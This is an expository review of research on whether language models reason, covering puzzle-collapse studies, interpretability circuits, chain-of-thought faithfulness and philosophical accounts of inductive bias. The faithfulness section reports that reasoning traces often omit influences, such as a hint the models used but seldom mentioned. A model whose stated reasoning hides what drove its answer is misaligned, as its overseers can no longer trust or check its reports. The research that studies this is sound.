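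McCoy and colleagues, in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), predicted language models' mistakes from the way the models learn. A model that has learned to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task. They tested this on tasks such as decoding ciphers like rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. A system that only applied the rule would do equally well on both. Likelihood therefore affects the answers, but a model could also be applying the rule and using likelihood to fill in uncertain letters, as people do with bad handwriting. McCoy and colleagues find it remarkable that a system trained to predict words can decode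 rot-13 at all.

### The Tower of Hanoi

A year after the kiwis, Apple researchers made problems longer on a much larger scale. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can grow without changing their rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
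- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line have to change places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought, then shorter ones as they neared the size where their accuracy fell to zero, although they were well below their length limits. Giving the models the full solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping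 made hardly any difference.

The number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each disk, which helps explain a sudden collapse. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would do as follows.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

But occasional slips don't explain all of the results. Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude scored nearly perfectly with five disks, but that with eight disks models typically made their first mistake at about the 40th move. The solver in the table would get past that move 96% of the time. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, yet went wrong before the 50th with twelve. The models seem to have done worse on the larger puzzles from early on. They may have remembered solutions for small numbers of disks, or stopped working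 through the moves carefully when there were thousands to write.

Claude also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and its solutions went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more pairs are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training. If so, a retrieval or interpolation account predicts this failure, because on that account familiarity with a puzzle matters more than the length of its solution.

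### Objections and reruns

The first objection was that the models had reached their output limit or had stopped short of writing out an absurdly long answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued this and concluded that such tests may fail to "distinguish reasoning from typing". Its author, Alex Lawsen, credited Claude Opus with most of the writing and later said it was a joke full of errors, as The Decoder reported. Others made the objection seriously. Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation organisation METR, pointed out that a model may not list the more than 32,000 moves needed for 15 disks but can write a short program that does. Chan thinks this shows a working understanding of the puzzle.

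Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first mistakes came long before any limit on length. They also reject programs as evidence, because solutions to these puzzles are common in training text. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and is testing what the student understands.

A second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues now restrict their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and note that models were already failing with three pairs.

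Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer can't be the whole problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

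In River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The larger puzzle can be solved by repeating an easy routine, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, for a total of 197 crossings. The smaller ones have very few valid solutions and no such routine. The model could therefore carry out a long series of steps without a mistake, at least when the steps repeated, but found it harder to search for an unusual solution.

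Other reruns mostly support the finding that something goes wrong in long tasks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) let a model make one Tower of Hanoi move at a time and see the new position after each, but this did not delay the collapse. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on problems made from circuits of increasing depth. Both collapsed on deep circuits but did much better when they could write and run code.

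Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, dismisses Apple's conclusion in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Bubeck says that the collapse came from a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. If Bubeck is right, Apple found a limitation of certain models in 2025, not of language models in general. Bubeck says it would be interesting to revisit the results, and rerunning the tests with current models and no tools would be an easy and direct way to check the claim.

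### What models can do now

The older failures have to be weighed against the results of newer models. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved, in a single attempt, the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model worked through its chain of thought, without a proof checker to correct it. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by June the best model could solve six or seven of ten new research-level problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) also cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A long proof fails if any essential step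 fails, so these results are hard to reconcile with a general inability to carry an argument through many steps.

Progress has also been fast on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Scores on the test therefore depend on the setup as well as the model.

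A high score doesn't show how a model got its answers. Quanta Magazine reports that Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on a set of visual analogy puzzles by using what the researchers called "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Suppose the intended rule is to remove the largest shape, but the largest shape in every example happens to be blue. A model that removes whatever is blue gets full marks with the wrong rule. Mitchell's finding came before the latest ARC-AGI-3 scores and concerns a different test, so it doesn't show that shortcuts produced those scores. But anyone who wants to use a score as evidence of abstraction should check which rule the model applied.

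Humanity's First Exam consists of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote 544 of them in 136 families of four close variants. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. The five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

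Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model with a 97% chance of getting each question right would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time, even if all four were equally easy for it. The questions are also a biased sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once. The exam shows that the best models still make mistakes on questions that most people can answer, but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

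Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists the two main kinds as misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, as one would expect if the model had misread the picture before reasoning about it.

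### What follows from a failure

One wrong answer can't tell us whether an ability is missing or unreliable. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates the two by putting each question to a model in several wordings with the same meaning, usually seven to ten of them. Let A be the proportion of wordings that the model answers correctly. Its ability to answer that question is

- reliable if A = 1
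- brittle if A is between 0 and 1
- absent if A = 0.

Brittleness alone is weak evidence against reasoning, since people are brittle too. The kind of mistake a model makes is more informative. Mistakes scattered at random look like slips in a procedure that the model otherwise follows. If the mistakes depend on how likely the right answer is as a piece of text, or on a phrase that usually signals subtraction, then some content-specific computation is affecting the result. The model may still have a general procedure that stronger associations sometimes override, as in the syllogism circuit that Millière and Buckner describe.

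Even when a model fails a reasoning task completely, the cause may be something other than poor reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf argue that an extra demand in a task excuses a failure only if it is independent of the ability being tested. Reading the colours of neon letters is plausibly independent of reasoning, so a model that misreads them has shown a weakness in perception. The Tower of Hanoi is harder to classify. Chan thinks a sensible solver would leave the chore of writing out thousands of moves to a program, while Shojaee and colleagues think that carrying out steps correctly is a large part of reasoning.

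Better measurements can narrow this disagreement. *LEAD* (2026) gives a model the best strategy for Hanoi and has it write down both its next move and the resulting position. Researchers can then distinguish a model that chooses the wrong move from one that chooses the right move but records the wrong position. The first error would suggest that the model can't apply the strategy, and the second that it loses track of the position, which also happens to people who understand Hanoi and try to play it in their heads.

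### Does success refute the retrieval account?

The new proofs are further evidence that language models don't simply retrieve stored answers. Nobody had solved the unit distance problem, so the training text contained no solution to retrieve.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In his view, the models have been trained on a vast number of examples of steps in arguments, and they combine similar steps into a plausible result. They have improved most in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the results there, which provides a clear signal for training. In many systems, other software also checks the model's output and sends it back for another attempt. Kambhampati thinks that in 2025 Apple found the limit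 of what models could then do this way, and that newer models have extended the limit mostly without learning the underlying procedures.

A new proof doesn't refute the view that language models only do approximate retrieval, because each step of the proof may still resemble something familiar. But human mathematicians also combine known techniques, and we don't conclude from this that they are only retrieving. If any success can count as approximate retrieval as long as its steps look like earlier ones, then no success could refute the view, and the claim that all reasoning is pattern matching has the same weakness. To avoid it, proponents of the retrieval view have to specify in advance what models won't be able to do.

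If models stitch together familiar steps, as Kambhampati's account holds, they should do worse as the steps become less familiar, even when the problem stays the same length and the prompt states every rule. Researchers could test this by inventing a formal system with unusual rules, training models on different numbers of examples of each rule, and then asking for proofs that use the common rules or the rare ones. Kambhampati's account predicts a large gap in performance between the two, while a model that had learned to apply any rule it was given would show little or no gap. The cipher results fit Kambhampati's account, but they come from GPT-4, and the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that current models depend less on familiarity than GPT-4 did.

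## What happens inside a network when it solves a reasoning problem?

An experiment with common and rare rules would show how much a model depends on familiar steps, but not how it reaches its answers. For example, suppose two solvers are given a short program that sets b = 8, then q = b, then z = q, and are asked for the value of z. One traces the variables back from z to 8, while the other always gives the number in the first line, so both answer 8. A better test can expose this shortcut, but no finite set of answers rules out every shortcut, so researchers also examine what happens inside the network.

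Researchers often begin with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some fact, such as the value of a variable z, from the network's activity. They then change that activity to test whether the network uses the information.

### Tracing a chain of variables

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 450,000 programs like the one above. Each had 16 lines that set a letter equal to a digit or another letter, and a final line with the letter whose value the model had to find. The answer was one to four steps back along a chain of letters. Other chains, some of which branched off the correct one, served as distractors.

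The network's accuracy on new programs rose in stages:

- At first it learned only that the answer is a digit. It was right about 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing.
- Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, because it had learned to give the number in the first line, or sometimes the second.
- Much later its accuracy rose above 99.9%, wherever the answer was and however many steps away.

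The shortcuts in the middle stage worked because longer chains tended to start near the top of the program. At that stage the network did better on long chains than on short ones, so anyone who took success on long chains as a sign of reasoning would have been misled.

Wu and colleagues used activation patching to see what the trained network was doing. They paired each program with a copy that differed only in the digit at the start of the chain, such as a 3 in place of the 8. They then ran the original program but overwrote the network's activity at one point with activity from the copy. If the answer changed to 3, the value was passing through that point. In the example, the value started at the 8, moved to the b in "q = b", then to the q in "z = q", and finally to the question, reaching each in a later layer. Certain attention heads moved the value, and one of them handled two different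 steps, which suggests that the network reuses a procedure.

Wu and colleagues also found that separate parts of the network's activity encode digits and letters. Overwriting only the digit part had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and overwriting only the letter part did so 87% of the time. The network therefore keeps a variable's name separate from its value, much as a computer keeps a memory address separate from its contents.

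When the answer was in the first line, the network still used the old shortcut, moving the digit almost directly to the end of the program. It used the general procedure only where the shortcut would fail. Whether this network uses a shortcut or a rule therefore depends on the program it is given.

This is the strongest evidence so far that learning from examples can produce computation that doesn't depend on content. But the network did only this task. It also saw all 26 letters in training, so the experiment doesn't test Marcus's requirement that a rule should work for a symbol the learner has never seen. And because each step back requires more layers, a 12-layer network can't follow a chain of unlimited length in a single pass.

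### A circuit for syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a general procedure in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model trained on ordinary text. They gave it "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the scores for C, the right answer, and B. With patching, they identified a circuit, a set of components that together produce the behaviour:

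1. Early layers favour B, because "all A are" was followed by B the first time.
2. Several heads detect that B occurs twice.
3. Another head uses this information to lower the score for B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the answer.

The model did worse when Kim and colleagues ablated the circuit's heads, and its performance fully recovered when they kept those heads and ablated all the others. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters, and with "Each A is B" in place of "All A are B".

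They then replaced the letters with real words. The circuit was still necessary, and it was nearly sufficient when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." It was not sufficient for false premises such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Other heads, which carry knowledge about the world, were affecting the result. Replacing the subject, "pilots", shouldn't affect the choice between "blond" and "people". Such a change reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 0.35% with letters, but by about 300% with words. The larger reduction was enough to reverse the preference on average, although the effect varied a good deal.

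This is a plausible mechanism for a content effect. Llama 3.2 1B, a newer model with a compatible circuit, was right every time with letters, 81% of the time with true premises and 70% with false ones. The interfering heads may serve the same function as the content-sensitive heads that Studdiford and Lupyan removed, but nobody has compared the two sets here.

The circuit reaches C by eliminating B, and Kim and colleagues point out that human experts don't reason this way. It was necessary and sufficient for only five of the 15 forms of syllogism they tested. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on the 15 forms ranged from 4% to 84%, where chance is 50%. All the forms were valid, and the model could not answer that nothing follows. In the invalid argument "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are C", B also occurs twice, so a procedure that suppresses repeated terms could lead to C even though the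 premises don't support it. The circuit is therefore largely independent of content, but these tests don't show that it distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones, as the rule behind a bare inferential transition would have to.

### Othello-GPT

An older case shows how the interpretation of a network can change. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported training a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could still use probes to read the state of the board from the network's activity. When the researchers altered that activity to flip a disc, the network's next moves became legal for the altered board. They took this as evidence of a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of the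 board and guides the network's behaviour.

Later work suggested that the network relied on a "bag of heuristics" to work out the board, and found no single, consistent procedure. The heuristics are many local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right result. For example, one rule might be that a certain disc is white if a certain move was played recently.

The later finding is compatible with the earlier one. The network represents the board and uses that representation, but builds it piecemeal. There is also no evidence that it plans by playing out future moves on its internal board. Whether it has a world model depends on whether the term requires a unified procedure or the ability to plan.

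### When the last line is enough

These studies describe what particular networks learned, but don't explain why one network learns a general procedure and another a collection of shortcuts. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, argue that the training data explain much of this difference. They treat pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning as two ends of a scale. A model recognises patterns when its next token depends on a lot of earlier text, and reasons step by step when it depends on only a little.

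Training text has *de Bruijn structure* if the last few tokens determine what can come next. The name comes from the de Bruijn graph, a diagram with a point for every short string of symbols and an arrow from each string to those that can follow it. A worked solution is a path along these arrows.

Suppose that every solution to some kind of problem has ten lines. Each line has six possible versions, and each version can lead to three versions of the next line. The number of possible solutions is

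6 × 3⁹ = 118,098

but the number of possible steps from one line to the next is only

9 × 6 × 3 = 162

A learner that picks up the steps separately can combine them into solutions it has never seen. Nadgir and colleagues prove that if examples are random solutions, the average number needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the solutions is at most

number of steps / ε

A solution counts as covered if each of its steps appears somewhere in the examples. In this case, covering 95% of the solutions would take at most about 3,240 examples. In tests on much larger graphs, transformers trained on as few as one in a hundred billion of the possible paths could reproduce more than 95% of all possible paths.

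Algebra has this structure if the writer records the current equation after every operation. A solution to −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122 could list only the operations "subtract 10, divide by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2". To get the answer, a reader would have to apply all of them to the original equation. A fuller solution also includes the intermediate equations −4(2x + 13) = −132, 2x + 13 = 33 and 2x = 20. A reader can finish from 2x = 20 without looking at the earlier lines.

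Nadgir and colleagues trained copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on different kinds of solution.

| What the model learned to write | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 56.4% |
| Operations, then the answer | 58.7% |
| Operations with the current equation after each, then the answer | 97.3% |

Writing out operations without equations hardly helped. As equations became less frequent, accuracy fell and the answers depended more on the whole preceding text. In a second task about who believes what in a story, models that kept a running record of each character's beliefs scored 87%. Models that wrote a narration of similar length without the record scored 44%, so the benefit didn't come from length alone.

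Writing equations frequently also made the models easier to disrupt. Nadgir and colleagues sometimes inserted a random operation, such as "add 5 to both sides", which the model then had to undo. With the most interference, models that wrote every equation got 190 answers right, against 428 for those that wrote none. But up to 35% of the correct answers from models that wrote no equations came after incorrect steps, compared with at most 3% for models that wrote every equation. When the researchers replaced the current equation with one from another problem, the models that wrote every equation tended to solve the new one, which showed that their answers followed from the last line.

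Larger models show some of the same structure. Nadgir and colleagues restricted Qwen3-14B to the question and its most recent 70 tokens while it did school arithmetic. It kept 75% of its usual accuracy, although its correct solutions averaged about 1,000 tokens. With 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it got nothing right. The random test is rather harsh, since scattered tokens don't make readable text, but the first result shows that much of the earlier working was dispensable.

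Højer treated dependence on a limited stretch of text as part of an argument that language models don't reason. In Nadgir and colleagues' account, dependence on a short stretch makes step-by-step reasoning learnable. Their account also fits Margolis's idea that a train of thought is a series of recognitions, because it doesn't specify how the model gets from one line to the next, so each step could be a learned pattern. They contrast reasoning with recognising the answer to a whole problem at once, which is narrower than pattern matching in the broad sense.

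### Why writing steps down adds power

In these experiments the written text contributed to the answers, and there is a mathematical reason why it can. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out in a single pass. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain that this confines a single pass to a class of problems called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the class excludes some problems that take many successive steps, such as working out the order of five cups after an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

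A chain of thought removes this limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it has to work out only one swap for each new line.

Pfau and colleagues tested what happens when a model writes only dots. Dots carry no results forward in the text, so they can't take a transformer beyond TC⁰, but they give the network extra positions at which to compute in parallel. One task gave the model pairs of digits, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and asked whether any three pairs had first digits that sum to a multiple of ten and second digits that do too, as 10, 73 and 27 do. A small transformer solved the task perfectly with dots but failed without them. It was hard to train because it learned to use the dots only when its training also included worked solutions whose steps could be done in parallel. More natural worked solutions weren't enough.

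Early commercial models gained nothing from such filler, but Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that newer ones do benefit. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition problems immediately, it got 45% right. It got 51% right when the prompt also included the numbers 1 to 300 before the answer, and meaningless Latin worked equally well. With a chain of thought, it solved about 91%. The extra computation that filler allows therefore explains only a small part of the benefit of a chain of thought on these problems.

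### Is the chain of thought the reasoning?

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. The cups example shows that written steps can be part of that process, but a model may also write steps that played no part in it.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models learned from solutions alone. Others learned to write out a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the solution. The trace lists the squares the algorithm considers and their estimated distance from the goal. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the traces so that each maze was paired with the trace from a different maze.

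The models trained without traces solved 10.0% of new mazes of the kind used in training, compared with 79.9% for those trained on correct traces and 83.3% for those trained on shuffled traces. The shuffled traces helped far more than the correct ones on another kind of maze. Further training that rewarded only correct solutions raised the shuffled-trace models to 99.5% on the first kind of maze, although their traces never became valid.

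So a trace can improve a model's answers without describing how it found them. But this doesn't show that models ignore meaningful traces. A model trained on shuffled traces has to find some other way to solve the maze, whereas one trained on correct traces may use what it writes. Of the latter model's correct solutions, 97.7% came with a completely valid trace. In a separate test with less training data, the figure fell to 52% on the hardest mazes, so even after training on correct traces, a model can often reach the right answer with a flawed one.

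Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps in the chains of thought of reasoning models. They slightly altered the numbers in one step, made the model answer, and compared its confidence in its original answer with and without the alteration:

effect = P(answer | original step) − P(answer | altered step)

They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two effects. The second measurement partly answers the objection that checking a correct sum is useful even though it changes nothing. If the earlier numbers are wrong, a check that the model really uses should lead it back to the right answer. In some cases the model wrote a correct check but did not use it.

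On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B had almost no effect. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the half of the steps that scored lowest for effect left accuracy largely unchanged, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

Much of the unnecessary text in a chain of thought may come after the model has reached its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models typically move from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the chain of thought ends. Stopping at that step shortened chains of thought by up to 55% with a negligible loss of accuracy.

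A chain of thought can also leave things out. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint in the question mentioned doing so less than 20% of the time. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, appears to work out elementary steps internally and write out only the crucial ones. A short chain of thought may therefore contain less padding but still be an incomplete record.

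Whether a chain of thought is faithful seems to depend on how difficult the problem is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. One would expect this from the mathematics, because if a problem takes more successive operations than one pass allows, the text has to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. Those results don't have to be readable to people, though, and on easier problems the model can work out the answer internally and write almost anything.

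### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval offers an explanation of why even irrelevant text can help. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that a model's chain of thought is like mumbling to jog one's memory. The words matter only because they make it easier to retrieve something useful from what the model learned in training. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suggest treating a chain of thought as an addition to the prompt that makes success more likely:

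P(solution | task + added text) > P(solution | task)

The added text can meet this condition without making sense. Training usually rewards the final answer and ignores the text before it, so it does little to make that text an accurate account of how the model reached the answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, also doubts that such training encourages faithful chains of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues add that one DeepSeek model mixed English and Chinese, and that its accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it to write readable English.

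Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He says that the model that solved the unit distance problem "is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone can read the chain of thought. But OpenAI published a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Readers can use such a summary to check that the argument is sound, but not to determine which of the original steps produced the result.

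The condition about added text is weak, because any helpful chain of thought meets it, including a perfectly logical one. The claim about retrieval is more specific, and it fits the mazes better than the equations. If the text only helped the model retrieve what it had learned, we wouldn't particularly expect the model to solve whatever equation someone had substituted. Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the text leads logically to the solution, and with the equations it did. However, Nadgir and colleagues had trained the model to write in exactly this form, and ordinary reasoning models aren't trained that way.

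The same test on the leading models would be more informative. Researchers could alter an intermediate result in a long proof and see whether the later steps change as the logic requires. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so outsiders can't run this test on the chains that produced the most impressive results.

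## What is a bias, and is every bias a fault?

A set of examples always fits more than one rule. In the shape puzzle, for instance, removing the largest shape and removing the blue one gave the same result. A learner that chooses one rule must therefore be relying on something besides the examples. Computer scientists call this an inductive bias and don't mean it as a criticism. Elsewhere "bias" usually is a criticism, and philosophers disagree about whether the two uses have anything in common.

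### Eight bowls of oats

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give an example with few enough possible rules to count. The task is to predict whether a bowl of oats will be tasty from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, is bright in colour, and smells. Three features give 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

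Suppose this person has tried six of the eight kinds, all except the two that are both bright and smelly. The three hot kinds were tasty and the three cold kinds were not. Only four of the 256 rules fit these results, and they make different predictions about the two untried kinds.

| Rule | Hot, bright and smelly | Cold, bright and smelly |
|---|---|---|
| Tasty if hot | Tasty | Not tasty |
| Tasty if hot, or if bright and smelly | Tasty | Tasty |
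| Tasty if hot, unless bright and smelly | Not tasty | Not tasty |
| Tasty if hot, but the reverse for bright and smelly bowls | Not tasty | Tasty |

For each untried bowl, two rules predict that it will be tasty and two predict that it won't. A learner that gives every surviving rule one vote therefore gets a tie both times, and can't predict anything beyond the bowls it has already tried. If the learner instead prefers rules that use only one feature, although nothing about the six bowls supports that preference, only "tasty if hot" qualifies. This breaks the tie, so the learner can predict both bowls.

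The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this point in 1980 and, as Gordon and desJardins report, used the word "bias" for any such basis for preference. Both kinds of system in the dispute over reasoning need such a bias. A network that relies on resemblance has to give some resemblances more weight than others, and a program that searches for rules has to favour some rules over others.

### Grue and the ugly duckling

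This is a small example of Hume's problem about habit. Someone can accept the six results and deny, without contradiction, that the next hot bowl will be tasty. Nelson Goodman added in the 1950s that even someone who is sure that past patterns will continue has to decide which patterns those are.

Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. "Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue" would have to mention a date to define "green".

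The same trick works with the oats. Let's call a bowl "chot" if it is hot, except that a bowl that is both bright and smelly is chot if it is cold. A learner could describe each bowl by whether it is chot, bright or smelly and still tell all eight kinds apart. The last rule in the table then becomes "tasty if chot", which uses one feature, while "tasty if hot" becomes a rule that needs all three. This learner has the same six results and the same preference for one-feature rules as the first learner, yet it makes the opposite prediction about both untried bowls. The bias therefore lies partly in the features a learner starts with and partly in its preference for simple rules.

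The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a related result, the "theorem of the ugly duckling". If every way of dividing things into two groups counts as a property, then any two different things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two, so an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another. With eight bowls there are 256 such properties. For any two bowls, there are 2⁶ = 64 properties that both have, because each of the other six can either have or lack the property. There are another 64 that both lack, and they differ on the remaining 128. These numbers are the same for every pair, so by this count two hot bowls that differ only in smell are no more alike than two that differ in everything.

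The theorem quantifies Goodman's complaint that any two things are alike in endlessly many ways. To find some things more alike than others, a learner must treat some properties as more important, so it needs a bias before it can match patterns.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved more general results, now known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Take any method of predicting the two untried bowls. Under one of the four remaining rules it gets both right, under two of them it gets one right, and under the last it gets both wrong. If the four rules are equally likely, its expected error is

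(0 + ½ + ½ + 1) / 4 = ½

which is no better than guessing. The same holds for any method and any incomplete set of examples. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Programmers often choose between predictors by testing them on data held back from training, a method called cross-validation. By Wolpert's reckoning, someone who chose whichever predictor did *worst* on the test would have just as much justification.

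The theorems depend on the assumption that every rule is equally likely. As Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995, this describes a universe in which nobody can learn anything. However many bowls a person has tasted, the chance that the next new kind is tasty stays at one half. The assumption is a strong claim about the world, though it may look neutral. Of the 256 rules, only six use exactly one feature, so the chance that one of them is true is about 2.3%. With ten features there are 1,024 kinds of bowl and 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, of which 20 use exactly one feature. The chance that one of these is true is a decimal with more than 300 zeros after the point, so anyone who makes the assumption is practically certain in advance that no such rule holds.

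Wolpert replied that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the world is of the kind in which the algorithm does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert needs to justify the equal weights just as much. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the theorems imply that general learning is futile, which contradicts experience. It says that one can prove that learning works, given a preference for the simplest theory and a bias towards structured environments. Such a proof also needs a measure of simplicity, since the learner with the word "chot" also chose the rule that was simplest in its own terms.

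A weaker theorem needs no assumption about how likely the rules are. For any method whose only input is data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. For example, if the last rule in the table is true, a learner that goes by temperature gets both untried bowls wrong, while a learner that goes by "chot" gets both right. So no such method succeeds in every situation where some method could, and every one has an inductive bias.

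Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that even this result does not apply to many standard algorithms, because the user gives them a *model* as well as data. The model might be the list of six one-feature rules. The algorithm then picks the rule on the list that makes the fewest mistakes. If the true rule is on the list, this algorithm finds it after the six bowls. An algorithm that picks the rule with the most mistakes ends up with "tasty if cold", which is wrong about everything. The first algorithm is therefore better than the second, relative to the model.

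The user still has to justify the model, perhaps from earlier experience with oats, but learning from that experience also required assumptions. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds this regress less troubling than Hume's circle, because at each stage someone has to defend a particular assumption about oats rather than the uniformity of nature as a whole. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this answers the sceptic, though they think it is closer to how people conduct real inquiries.

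Wolpert claimed only that nobody can prove one algorithm better than another without assuming something about the world. He denied that algorithms are equivalent in practice, and the theorems don't imply that one bias is as good as another in the real world.

### Bias as whatever fills the gap

Philosophers say that evidence *underdetermines* a conclusion when it is also compatible with other conclusions. In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) defines bias by its role in overcoming this problem, as does Johnson. On their *functional account*, a bias is whatever leads a person or machine to draw one conclusion rather than another from inconclusive evidence, so "bias exists anywhere induction does", as Johnson puts it.

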